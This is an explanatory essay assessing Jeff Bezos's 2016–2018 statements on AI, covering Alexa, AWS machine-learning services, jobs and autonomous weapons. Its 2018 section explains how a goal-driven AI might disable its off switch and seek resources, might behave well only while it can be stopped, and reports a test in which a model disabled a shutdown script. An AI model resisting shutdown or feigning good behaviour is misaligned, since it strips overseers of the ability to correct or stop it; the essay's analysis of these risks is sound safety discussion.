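# Jeff Bezos's remarks on AI from 2016 to 2018, and how his later views compare

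## 2016: the Code Conference interview and the AI of its day

Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994 as an online bookshop and ran it as chief executive until 2021. Between 2016 and 2018 he told several audiences that artificial intelligence (AI), a broad term for software that does tasks people normally need intelligence to do, was in or entering a "golden" period and would change society greatly. The earliest of these remarks came in an interview at the Code Conference in California on 31 May 2016. The AI he had in mind worked very differently from ChatGPT, which was released six and a half years later, and he had a product to sell, both of which affect how much credit his remarks deserve.

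In 2016 Bezos was 52 and, according to Forbes, the fifth-richest person in the world, with $45 billion. Amazon had just made a profit on $29 billion of quarterly sales, according to *Amazon's Bezos*, USA Today's report from the conference, carried by First Coast News. The money came mostly from the online shop and from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and software tools to other organisations. Bezos also owned the Washington Post and the rocket company Blue Origin. He spoke at business conferences for only a few hours a year, Bloomberg's *AI, Trump, and Gawker* estimated, so reporters wrote down much of what he said.

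Nearly all the AI they were writing about was machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. To build a program that recognises dogs, engineers collect many pictures, label the ones with dogs, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Amazon had long used machine learning to decide which products to recommend. By 2016 the method also worked for much harder problems, including speech recognition and machine vision (recognising what is in images or video). Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told the same conference that machines now beat people at "very specific problems" of this kind, according to BCG, a consultancy and founding sponsor of the event. Google's AlphaGo program had recently defeated one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a feat many developers had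 thought was several years off, according to SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of a few"* (2016).

These were all narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, could only play Go. AI handled open-ended conversation badly, and Microsoft had just apologised for a chatbot that picked up racist remarks on Twitter. Reuters' *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described that episode alongside the executives' enthusiasm.

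### How Alexa turned speech into an action

Alexa was Amazon's voice assistant, and the Echo was the loudspeaker through which Amazon first sold it, from November 2014. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, explained the design in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016). Amazon put very little computing into the box on the kitchen counter and did the work in its data centres. A request went through roughly these steps:

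1. A small program on the Echo checked incoming sound for one word, "Alexa". Amazon chose the name partly because the hard consonant in the X makes it easier to pick out from other speech.
2. When the program detected the word, the Echo sent the sound that followed to Amazon's servers.
3. A speech-recognition model there turned the sound into text.
4. Another model did the natural language understanding, which is the work of getting from the words to what the person means. In practice it matched the text to one of a list of known requests and picked out the details. From "ask Uber to order me a car" it had to extract the service and the thing wanted.
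5. Ordinary code, which a programmer had written in advance, carried out the request, and a synthetic voice gave the reply.

Outside developers could add to the list. Amazon called these additions "skills", and by July 2016 there were more than 1,500, including one that recited facts about cats.

Alexa therefore used machine learning to recognize speech and sort requests, but people had to write every action beforehand. Limp said it still lacked short-term memory, long-term memory, and a grasp of context and of who was speaking. Real conversation, he said, would take "a long time". A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works differently. Engineers train one model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write, converse and carry out many tasks that nobody specified in advance. No such system existed in 2016. Google researchers published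 the transformer, the design that today's LLMs use, a year later.

### The interview with Walt Mossberg

Mossberg, a technology journalist, was editor-at-large of Recode, the news site that ran the conference. When the talk turned to Alexa, Bezos broadened it to natural language understanding, machine learning in general, and AI. Nusca (2016), in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos*, quotes him as saying that their effect on society over the next 20 years was "probably hard to overstate".

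Reporters quoted that sentence slightly differently. The Associated Press, in *Amazon's Jeff Bezos* (2016), has "how big of an impact", as do Nusca and Bloomberg. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* has "how much of an impact" and, like First Coast News, omits "probably". Three newsrooms have the same unpolished phrase, which is decent evidence that he used it, so their version is the better one to quote. The full recording, posted as *Jeff Bezos Interview, RE/Code Conference*, would settle the exact wording.

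Other variations distort his meaning more. Reuters quoted Bezos as saying "we're on the edge of a golden era", but Business Insider replaced "edge" with "beginning". The difference matters because "edge" implies that the era had not yet started, whereas in 2017 he said "it is a golden age", as GeekWire reported. He also said AI was in the first of a baseball game's nine innings, with perhaps only the first batter having come up. First Coast News quoted this as "We're the first guys up to bat", which turns a remark about the whole field into a boast about Amazon.

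His reasons were mostly that better algorithms, far more computing power and huge sets of training data (the examples from which a machine-learning system learns) had arrived together, and that people were starting to solve problems nobody could solve before. People had dreamed since early science fiction of a computer they could talk to and give jobs to, and he said that dream "is coming true". In a 2016 clip that WBUR's *The Prime Effect* replayed, he explained that the model for Alexa was the computer in Star Trek.

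He also said Amazon had been working behind the scenes for four years and had about 1,000 people on the effort. Some outlets reported that the 1,000 people worked on AI in general, but they almost certainly worked on Alexa, since Reuters and the Associated Press reported it that way and Limp gave the same figure for Alexa six weeks later. The four years also refer to Alexa rather than to all of Amazon's AI work. The actual time may be a little longer, since Brad Stone, a journalist who has written two books on the company, told WBUR that Bezos had the idea in late 2010.

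The years and staff Amazon devoted to the product show that the company believed in it, but they are weak evidence that society will change. Bezos came closer to making that case when he conceded that computers were nowhere near as efficient as human brains, which, in Bloomberg's account, left room for improvement for at least a couple of decades. This may be the nearest thing to a reason for the 20-year figure.

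Bezos was more definite about the industry. He said all the major technology companies would build such systems, as would hundreds of startups. The average household would use several AI agents, meaning assistants that act on a person's behalf, with different specialities. According to VentureBeat, he said "you may not ask the same AI for everything". He thought Alexa might become a fourth pillar of Amazon, alongside the marketplace, Prime membership and AWS. Voice would not replace phones or displays, he said, because "as long as people have eyes, they have screens".

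### Data and privacy

Bezos thought big companies had an advantage "right now" because of their training data. Speech recognition illustrates the probable reasoning. A recogniser needs recorded examples of different accents, running taps and echoing rooms. A company with millions of customers collects these examples as it serves them, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Limp described this loop when he said that Alexa trained itself constantly in the cloud and got better with use. Digital Trends reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attributed his company's lead to the same advantage, saying Google received ten times as many queries as anyone else.

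Amazon's history complicates the argument. Janet Slifka, a research director on Alexa, told WBUR that in 2012 nobody would have listed Amazon among the companies working on language understanding. It had customers and shopping records but very little speech data. So it rented houses and apartments, first around Boston, and paid a stream of people to come in and read from scripts. By 2014 this programme had multiplied Amazon's store of speech data by 10,000. The edge that Bezos described was therefore at least partly financial.

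The people reading the scripts did not know that Alexa prototypes were listening under pieces of cloth. According to WBUR, Bezos learned of the programme only afterwards and was happy with the results. This fits poorly with his statement to Mossberg, quoted in *Echo, Alexa Are Only For Starters, Bezos Says* (Zeman, 2016), that a company collecting and storing data must "be clear about what you're doing". His example was that Amazon greets shoppers by name so that they know they are not anonymous. The example is weak because the greeting shows shoppers that Amazon knows who they are, but not what a microphone in the kitchen records.

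Bezos took a clearer position on government access to data. He said Amazon stood with Apple, which had been resisting an FBI demand for help unlocking an iPhone. He called the tension between privacy and national security "an issue of our age" and left it to the citizens of a democracy to work out.

### Pichai, Rometty and Musk at the same conference

Pichai described AI much as Bezos did. TechWeb's *Google's Sundar Pichai* reported that he called AI an inflection point and said it was "still early days for all of us", but expressed confidence that Google was ahead. He expected computing to move from particular devices into the surroundings, where people would count on it being there.

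Ginni Rometty, who ran IBM, went further and gave a date. She had "no doubt" that within five years AI, which IBM preferred to call "cognitive" computing, would affect every decision people made, from health care to finance. Fortune (2016) described the technology as the biggest bet IBM would make in its 105-year history. By 2021, AI was plainly not affecting every decision. Her prediction could at least be tested within a few years, while it is hard to imagine what evidence would refute Bezos's "probably hard to overstate".

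Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, dwelt on the dangers of AI. "Not all AI futures are benign", he said, and his main fear was that a few companies, or a despot, would hold the most powerful systems. He had co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, to spread that power. Like Bezos, he wanted everybody to have an AI agent, but for a different reason. In Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'* he argues that if AI power is spread widely enough, the combined will of everyone else can overcome a bad actor. Bezos saw the agents as a convenience and a market, and the outlets that covered his interview reported no comparable worry from him about AI itself.

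These speakers' agreement that AI would be enormous is weak evidence, because they were all selling or funding it.

### What became of the forecasts

Bezos's large claim covers the 20 years to 2036, so it is too early to judge, but his smaller claims are old enough to check, starting with those about Alexa.

The Echo sold well but did not become a fourth pillar of Amazon's business. Amazon shipped about five million devices in the first two years, according to WBUR, and hundreds of millions since. Limp had explained in 2016 that Amazon sold the hardware at roughly cost and meant to earn a little each time an owner bought something. When an analyst asked him whether the Echo was bringing in more shopping, he replied that it was too early to tell. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Owners mostly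 wanted timers, weather and music, and Amazon could earn little from requests like setting a timer.

Natural conversation with computers was also slow to arrive. In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says 'broken' Google Voice assistant...*, Robison (2022) reported that Pichai was still pointing to a "broken" voice assistant at the 2022 Code Conference, this time as evidence that AI was not sentient. Less than three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was more or less the computer people could talk to naturally that Bezos had said in 2016 "is coming true", but it came six years later and from a company that sold no speakers. Amazon then rebuilt its assistant on LLMs, using its own models and those of Anthropic, a startup founded in 2021. It announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and opened it to all its US customers in February 2026.

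His forecast of hundreds of startups was safe, and if anything too low. His claim that big companies' data gave them an advantage is harder to judge. OpenAI was about six months old when Musk promoted it at Code, and it had no shop or search engine from which to gather customers' records. It did not need them, because LLMs learn largely from text that anyone with enough storage can collect from the web. Computing power, and the money to pay for it, became scarcer than data. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*, recount that after ChatGPT, analysts and even a former Google chief executive declared Google behind, despite all its search queries. Google later recovered, and its size helped, but it is difficult to say how much of the recovery came from data rather than chips, cash and staff. Bezos had claimed the advantage only for the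 present, and he expected startups to make advances of their own.

Bezos was about half right about agents. Many people now use more than one AI assistant, but the assistants that ordinary households use have mostly not specialised, since a single LLM can draft a letter, correct a spreadsheet and plan a holiday. Screens stayed, as he said they would, and ChatGPT itself began as a text box.

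## 2017: why he called AI a renaissance and a golden age

At the Code Conference, Bezos had placed AI's golden era in the near future. Eleven months later, at the Internet Association's annual gala in Washington, he spoke of it in the present tense. When the association's president, Michael Beckerman, asked him about AI and machine learning, he said, "It is a renaissance, it is a golden age". GeekWire, which published a long extract and the video, thought the question especially energised him.

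The gala probably took place between Monday 1 May and Friday 5 May 2017. GeekWire wrote only that Bezos had appeared "this week", and Retail Dive mentioned that GeekWire's report came out on a Saturday, which would be 6 May.

The Internet Association was a lobbying group for internet companies, which funded it. Amazon, Google, Facebook and eBay were among its founders in 2012. Membership grew from 10 companies to more than 40 under Beckerman, according to the Milken Institute's *Michael Beckerman*. The group closed at the end of 2021 after Microsoft, Uber and others withdrew their support. The Internet Association's notice for its 2018 gala gives an idea of the format, listing awards for two senators, a "fireside chat" with the head of Airbnb, and proceeds to an after-school charity. Bezos was talking to the head of a group that his own company helped to fund, a gentler setting than an interview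 with a journalist like Mossberg.

### Problems out of science fiction

His first reason was that machine learning was solving problems that had belonged to science fiction for decades. He gave natural language understanding and machine vision as examples.

The evidence supported what he said about vision. In ImageNet, the best-known contest for recognising objects in photographs, a program got five guesses at each picture. The 2011 winner missed the right label about 26% of the time, and the 2015 winner missed it less than 4%. Language was further behind. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2016 that their software transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals did. But transcribing a sentence is much easier than understanding it, and Alexa was still matching requests to a list.

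"Renaissance" is a fair word for the history. Researchers had been building neural networks, the kind of program behind most of these results, since the 1950s, and enthusiasm for AI had collapsed at least twice when results fell short of promises. Bezos did not explain why this revival would last when earlier ones had not, but his examples suggest a reason, that companies were already using the methods in everyday business.

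Futurism's *Amazon’s CEO Says We’re Living in the Golden Age of AI* took the remarks to mean that AI was something to celebrate, not fear. It sensibly added that he was talking about the machine learning of the day, not superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than people). It also claimed that AI could already do serious work as a doctor or lawyer, which goes well beyond the published extracts of his talk. The extracts don't mention danger either, but he was answering a general question, and a year later he named autonomous weapons as a fear.

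### The horizontal layer and what lies beneath the surface

Bezos then called machine learning and AI "a horizontal enabling layer" that would improve every business, government organisation and philanthropy. The term comes from business software, where a "horizontal" product, such as a database, serves every industry and a "vertical" one serves a single industry, such as dentistry. Economists have a similar concept, the general-purpose technology, and their usual example is electricity. If AI is one, most of its effect will appear in the costs and products of other industries, so the sales of AI companies will be a poor measure of it.

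The effect may also be hard to see from outside. Bezos called Alexa and Amazon's delivery drones "the showy ones" and said "a lot of the value" came from uses beneath the surface, including better search results, product recommendations and inventory forecasts. Retail Dive noted that drone delivery was not yet commercially available. The hidden uses were already running, so they are better evidence for his claim, although he gave no figures for them.

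Forecasting shows how such a use works. Suppose a warehouse sells umbrellas (the example and its numbers are invented). It sells about 80 in a dry week and 160 in a rainy one, one week in four is rainy, and the manager accepts running out in one week out of ten. A planner who ignores the weather has to hold about 170 umbrellas every week to stay within that limit. With machine learning, the work goes like this:

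1. Engineers collect the records of past weeks. Each record has the number of umbrellas sold and whatever the company knew beforehand, such as the weather forecast, the price and the time of year.
2. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions come close to the actual sales. The engineers then check the model on weeks they had kept back.
3. For the coming week the model produces a range. If the weather forecast is dry, there is a nine-in-ten chance that customers will want 95 umbrellas or fewer. If it is rainy, the figure is 200.
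4. An ordinary program subtracts the stock already on the shelves. With a dry week ahead and 60 umbrellas left, it orders 35.
5. After the week ends, the new sales go into the records and the engineers retrain the model.

The warehouse now holds about 121 umbrellas on average instead of 170, with the same risk of running out. This saves space and money, and customers don't notice the difference. The method can still go wrong in ways that take some skill to spot. If the umbrellas sell out on a Tuesday, that week's sales records understate demand, so a carelessly built model will order too few again.

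These hidden uses don't quite fit the talk of science fiction, since companies had forecast demand with statistics for decades without anyone thinking of it that way. In April 2017 Amazon researchers described DeepAR, a model that learns from the sales of many products at once, and reported accuracy about 15% better than the best earlier methods, but this was an improvement to an old technique. The breakthroughs that justified the word "renaissance" were mostly in language and vision, while much of the value Bezos described came from more mundane uses such as forecasting.

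### The argument in the shareholder letter

Bezos had made much of this case three weeks earlier in his annual letter to shareholders, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. The letter already mentioned the drones and Alexa and used the phrase "beneath the surface", so the gala remarks were hardly improvised. Lashinsky (2017), in *What Makes Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Such a Visionary Leader*, reported that the letter came out on a Wednesday, which was 12 April.

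The letter is mostly about how a large company avoids decline, which Bezos called "Day 2". One of his four defences was to embrace powerful outside trends quickly, and AI was his example of an obvious one. He wrote that such trends are "not that hard to spot" because people talk and write about them so much, but that large organisations find them strangely hard to embrace. Lashinsky agreed, and added that a company that has spent a long time debating whether something will be big is probably too late. How much people discuss a trend seems to me too easy a test for picking one, because people also talked and wrote a great deal about 3D television.

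Bezos's main argument for AI in the letter was that computers had for decades automated tasks that programmers could describe with "clear rules and algorithms", and that machine learning now did the same for tasks "where describing the precise rules is much harder".

Calculating postage is a task of the older kind because a programmer can easily write down the rule: weigh the parcel, look up the destination, read off the price. Almost anyone can tell a photograph of a boot from one of a shoe at a glance, but nobody can state the rule for doing so in terms of the picture's millions of pixels. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". Machine learning gets around this problem by finding a workable rule from labelled examples, often one that no person could read.

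This is the best support for the "horizontal" claim, although Bezos did not state the last step. Every sizeable institution has people who sort letters, spot odd invoices or judge which cases are urgent, and they mostly work without written rules. If software can learn such tasks from examples, it can be useful nearly everywhere.

The argument requires examples and some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but a foundation choosing which of three peace negotiations to fund has few comparable cases, and its staff may not agree on what success would look like. With the methods of 2017, the letter's reasoning supported a claim about "many tasks in most institutions", which is still a large claim but smaller than the one Bezos made at the gala.

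### The business of selling the tools

Bezos told Beckerman that he was most excited about selling these techniques through AWS. Applying machine learning to an institution's own problems took a lot of expertise, so organisations had to compete for the best PhDs, and many lost. AWS would make the techniques easy enough for those organisations to use.

In the letter, Bezos described Amazon Lex, which handled natural language understanding, Polly, which generated speech, and Rekognition, which analysed images. A customer's program sent text or an image to Amazon over the internet and got back a result, with "no machine learning expertise required". Customers who wanted to build their own models could rent suitable computers with the software already installed. Bezos wrote that customers were using these services for early disease detection and for increasing crop yields, but he named no customer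 and gave no results. Retail Dive wondered whether AWS would offer a package of tools or build systems for other companies. In November 2017 Amazon launched SageMaker, a service that let customers' own developers build and train models.

Bezos said, "I think we can build a great business doing that." AWS already earned about $3.1 billion of Amazon's $4.2 billion operating profit in 2016. GeekWire noted that Microsoft and Google also sold AI services but that AWS was the leading cloud provider. Business Standard read the letter's passage on AI as the most concrete sign of where Amazon would keep investing.

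His commercial interest does not make the claim false. Amazon wanted to sell machine learning partly because it had found the technique useful itself. Its internal use is fairly good evidence, because a company that forecasts its own stock badly loses money. Sales of the tools are weaker evidence, at least at first, because AWS charges for computing time whether or not the customer's project works. Customers who keep paying for years presumably benefit, but in 2017 most had barely started.

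Bezos's commercial interest is a reason to distrust parts of what he said. The institutions he meant by "every" were all possible customers, and a seller has a motive to describe the tools as easy and leave out the projects that fail. His remark about scarce experts appears to have been true, but it also helped sell the tools.

### Could machine learning improve every institution?

Bezos said there was "no institution in the world that cannot be improved with machine learning". Taken literally, this is almost impossible to disprove, because it requires only that each institution have one helpful use for machine learning, however small. A village charity with three volunteers and an email account already benefits from a spam filter, which uses machine learning. If someone found an institution with no good use for it today, Bezos could reply that one will turn up.

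The claim becomes interesting if "improved" means that the benefit exceeds both the full cost and what the institution would gain by spending the money elsewhere. Evidence could then count against it. One could compare similar schools or charities with and without the tools, or count how many projects their owners abandon after a fair trial.

Amazon also abandoned a project of its own, a program to score job applicants that its engineers began building in 2014, Reuters reported in October 2018. They trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, a few months before the gala. The project shows that a company with plenty of data and experts could still fail at a task that looked suitable, though it does not refute Bezos, since Amazon gained from machine learning elsewhere.

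In the same shareholder letter, Bezos told managers to "resist proxies", meaning stand-ins such as a survey score or a correctly followed process that people start to pursue in place of the result they want. He did not connect this warning to his remarks on AI in the letter, but it applies well to the hiring program. Engineers always build a machine-learning system around a proxy, because they have to give it a measurable target. The hiring program's target was resemblance to past applicants, which is a poor proxy for being good at the job.

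He also said little about the difficulty of adopting AI beyond the shortage of experts. Institutions have to clean up their records, change how people work and check the output for errors. The history of electricity suggests that this can take decades. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories got most of the benefit of electricity only in the 1920s, some four decades after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors.

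Finally, an institution can get better at something that harms other people. Amazon sold Rekognition to police forces, which could use it to search arrest photographs for a suspect's face. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, used it to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the group had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when police should use at least 95%. That may be right, but Amazon had designed the tool for customers without machine-learning expertise, and a police force without that expertise could easily have left the default in place too.

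## 2018: jobs, runaway AI and autonomous weapons

In April 2018, about a year after he called AI a golden age, Bezos said that people worried too much about AI taking over the world or taking their jobs, but that autonomous weapons frightened him. He was speaking on the evening of 20 April at a leadership forum in Dallas hosted by former President George W. Bush. The Bush Center's event notice, *Forum on Leadership Closing Conversation featuring Jeff Bezos* (2018), gives the venue as Moody Coliseum at Southern Methodist University (SMU). Kenneth Hersh, who ran Bush's presidential centre, interviewed him, according to SMU (2018).

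CNBC reported the remarks in May, and most later accounts copied their quotations from it, so their matching wording is weak evidence that the quotations are accurate. Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk; Says AI More Likely to Help Than Hurt* has the most complete set of quotations. Readers can check them against the YouTube recording that accompanies Hedge Fund Alpha's *Forum On Leadership*. The organisers seem to have been more interested in Bezos's work on rockets than in his views on AI. In the Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters*, the summary of his talk is about space travel, and the AI speaker is D. Scott Phoenix, co-founder of Vicarious, a startup Bezos had invested in that hoped to build AI as capable as a person.

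### The "general AI overlord"

Bezos said that the idea of a "general AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was "overhyped". His first reason, according to the payments-news site PYMNTS, was that current technology could produce only narrow AI, not a general AI that sets its own objectives. His second was that if someone did build a general AI, he thought it "unlikely that such a thing's first instincts would be to exterminate us" and more likely that it would help. He concluded that nobody needed to worry about it "today".

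He was right about the systems of 2018. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, could learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but nothing else. Such limits were a reason to expect no takeover in 2018, but they have little bearing on later decades, so his long-term case depends on the remark about instincts.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had published an argument in 2008 that makes a machine's instincts largely irrelevant. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he claimed that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. Suppose a company gives a very capable AI system a single goal, to deliver as many parcels as possible this year (the example and its numbers are invented). The reasoning goes like this:

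1. The system compares plans by how many parcels it expects each one to deliver.
2. If it runs all year, it will deliver 100 million. There is a one-in-ten chance that the staff will switch it off halfway, because its lorries keep a town awake at night, and then it will deliver 50 million. On average it can expect 95 million.
3. Disabling the off switch would take effort that costs a million deliveries, after which it can expect 99 million. By its own measure this is the better plan.
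4. More lorries, money and computing power would raise the total further, and other people own them.

The system in this example tampers with the switch because nobody included the town's sleep in its goal, not because it hates anyone. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since a system that is switched off achieves very little.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added two points that bear on what Bezos said. A system could combine great intelligence with nearly any goal, so intelligence alone is no reason to expect it to be kind. And a system with a goal its makers would forbid might behave well while they could still stop it, so its *first* actions would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

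Bezos had probably come across these ideas. The New York Times (2018) named his annual conference in Palm Springs among the places where people were debating the risks of AI.

Elon Musk was making the same argument in public. In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary released two weeks before the Dallas talk, he said that AI need not be evil to destroy humanity, and compared people to ants whose hill lies in the path of a new road. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died that March, had made a similar comparison in 2015. He wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice, and imagined engineers about to flood an anthill for a hydroelectric scheme. Hawking thought AI might turn out very well or very badly depending on how its makers prepared. Musk was gloomier, and in March 2018 he called making superintelligence compatible with humanity the most pressing existential crisis people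 faced. Bezos doubted that AI would be hostile, but this didn't contradict Musk, as Beebom suggested, because Musk and Hawking had both said that AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

Bezos could have made the better reply that the argument depends on a particular kind of machine. The parcel system pursues one goal without limit, plans far ahead, and understands that it has an off switch. A translation program does none of this, however good it gets, because it only turns one sentence into another. Perhaps companies can get most of the benefit of AI from such programs. Even a system that does pursue goals may have modest ones, for which seizing a warehouse would not be worth the effort.

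Engineers may also be able to build systems with an incentive to keep their off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley considered a machine that tries to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If the machine disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 7 minus 6, or 1. If it lets the owner stop the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 7, so leaving the owner in charge better serves the machine's aim. This works only while the machine remains unsure and the owner judges well, and nobody has shown how to give a powerful system exactly this aim.

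Later experiments partly support both sides. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model often disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. This is roughly what Omohundro predicted, and it involved no hostility. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared in a similar test once the instructions made it clear that shutdown came first, which was an easy fix but one that someone had to think of.

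These replies make a takeover less likely than Omohundro's chess robot suggests. They also depend on people choosing safe designs and testing them, which one would expect worried people to do. "Overhyped" was a fair description of newspaper stories about robot uprisings, but it was a weak reason not to work on the problem in 2018, because such work takes years and nobody knew how many were left. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* includes an account of Musk arguing that AI might go from harmless to dangerous before anyone realised.

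### Bulldozers, shovels and teaspoons

Bezos told Hersh that people, himself included, are "so unimaginative about what future jobs are going to look like". He said a farmer in 1918 would not have believed that massage therapists and dog psychiatrists would one day exist. Retail Dive reported that he expected automation to improve the quality of jobs and make society richer overall. He hoped that more people could have a career, or even a calling, as routine work declined.

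He made the case at more length in New York on Thursday 1 November 2018, at a benefit for FIRST, a charity that runs robotics competitions for schoolchildren. A photo caption in the charity's press release gives the date as 2 November, but the text of the release, FIRST (2018), gives the 1st, and Bloomberg put the talk on a Thursday night. Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs, interviewed him. The setting was again friendly, since FIRST was giving Bezos an award and Amazon was announcing money for computer science classes in 2,000 high schools. Bloomberg reported that more than 10,000 people now worked on Alexa, ten times the figure Bezos had given in 2016.

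Bezos told Isaacson it was very unlikely that AI would "make humans have no jobs". He said society could create many jobs by getting rid of bulldozers, and even more by replacing shovels with teaspoons, but this would not make it wealthier. Economists usually credit this old joke to Milton Friedman. Bezos was still calling fears about jobs overblown in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from a conference in Paris.

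He summed up the reasoning by saying that every gain in productivity "increases our wealth as a society, and increases the jobs", and makes them more interesting. He left out the steps in between, but an invented canal can supply them:

1. A town needs a canal. With shovels, the digging takes 100 people a year at $50,000 each, which comes to $5 million.
2. With bulldozers it takes 10 drivers, who cost $500,000, plus $1 million for machines and fuel. The town saves $3.5 million.
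3. The $1 million supports about 20 jobs at the firms that make and fuel the bulldozers.
4. The townspeople spend the $3.5 million on other things, such as a school, restaurant meals and massages. At the same wage, that pays for 70 more jobs.

There are still 100 jobs, and the town has a canal and everything the other 70 people produce. This is a good argument that productivity creates wealth, but a weaker argument that it creates more jobs, since the number of jobs stayed the same. The teaspoon story doesn't strengthen the case for more jobs, because the poorer society in it has more digging jobs. It shows that employment on its own is a bad goal.

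History mostly supports Bezos. More than a quarter of American workers were on farms in 1918 and fewer than 2% are now, yet the rest found other work. His favourite example, massage, is weaker than it sounds, because the occupation already existed when London had a Society of Trained Masseuses in 1894. The farmer might still have laughed at the idea of ordinary people paying for a massage. More people later became able to afford one, which arguably supports Bezos's case better than his own version does.

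The argument depends on the assumption, in its fourth step, that people will keep an advantage at some kind of paid work. The town's savings go to cooks and masseurs because a bulldozer can't cook or give a massage. If machines could do those jobs more cheaply, the town would spend the money on machines. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the 1980s. Earlier inventions had given horses new work, but after the tractor and the lorry, horses could do little more cheaply than machines. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1918 to some 3 million by 1960.

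At the same benefit, Bloomberg's reporter asked guests what they would like a robot to do. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman chose "massage on demand", unintentionally raising the problem.

Economists reply to Leontief that as long as machines are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn the most, which leaves other work for people even if machines are better at everything. But that work may not pay enough to live on. If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more. People have one protection that horses lacked, because customers sometimes want a human to do the work, perhaps including massage. It is uncertain whether there is enough such work for everybody.

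Bezos's two optimistic claims are therefore connected. His view of jobs is quite likely to be right if AI stays narrow, like a bulldozer, but much less likely if someone builds a general AI that can do most of what people do. In Dallas he discussed such a system only as a possible threat to human life, and the reports don't show him asking how it would affect wages if it turned out not to be one.

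He also spoke of "our wealth as a society", which can grow while many people lose out. During the early Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose for about half a century while wages hardly rose. Bill Gates had this kind of problem in mind in 2017 when he suggested taxing robots to slow automation and pay for retraining. Gates also expected automation to make society richer, and differed from Bezos mainly in wanting the government to manage the change, although Beebom presented the two men as opposites.

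### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. An example is a drone launched to hit anything that looks like a tank, as opposed to one that a soldier fires while watching its camera. Bezos called autonomous weapons "extremely scary", and PYMNTS reported that he said existing technology was enough to make some of the frightening ideas real. This fits with his calm about AI overlords, because an autonomous weapon needs only narrow AI and a person willing to use it.

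PYMNTS also paraphrased him as wanting an international treaty similar to the Geneva Conventions. The idea was already well established. In an open letter in August 2017, Musk and other technology executives had warned of "weapons of terror" and an arms race, according to Fortune (2017). Governments had been discussing the subject at the United Nations until a week before the Dallas talk. Kumar (2018), in *FLI April, 2018 Newsletter*, reported that nearly all of them wanted to keep human control over such weapons but that many disagreed about what "meaningful human control" meant. By July, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states that favoured a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 that had called for some kind of binding agreement.

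The main difficulty was disagreement over definitions, which Bezos is not reported to have addressed. It is debatable, for example, whether a human is deciding when an officer approves 20 targets a minute from a software-generated list. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its software, which an inspector can't see from outside. The introduction to an April debate at the Washington think tank Brookings (2018) described a second camp that preferred to build gradually on existing law rather than create a new treaty.

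That autumn Bezos twice spoke in favour of working with the US military. On 19 September, at the Air Force Association's conference in Maryland, he made what Cosmic Log (2018) called a "subtle sales pitch" for AWS and for Blue Origin's rockets. The transcript in GeekWire (2018) supports that description. He urged the armed forces to buy commercial products instead of commissioning their own, citing AWS as an example. He said a cloud service with thousands of customers improves faster than a private one, just as a doctor with hundreds of patients learns more than one who treats a single person. He also told the audience that "you never want a fair fight".

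The second occasion was the Wired25 conference in San Francisco on 15 October. A week earlier, Google had dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some required certifications. Bezos, whose company was still bidding, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies "turn their back" on the Defense Department (AFP, *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project*, 2018). *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Bezos also said he knew some people felt conflicted, and that he thought leaders should make the right decision even when it is unpopular. Some Amazon employees had asked him to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

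Bezos stood to gain from this view, but he probably believed it. Defense One (2019) reported that he used almost the same line 14 months later, and quoted the journalist Franklin Foer on Bezos's grandfather, who had worked on missile defence for the Pentagon. According to Business Insider, Bezos also worried at Wired25 that some technologies would be "very useful to autocratic regimes". That is a reason to want democracies to have them too.

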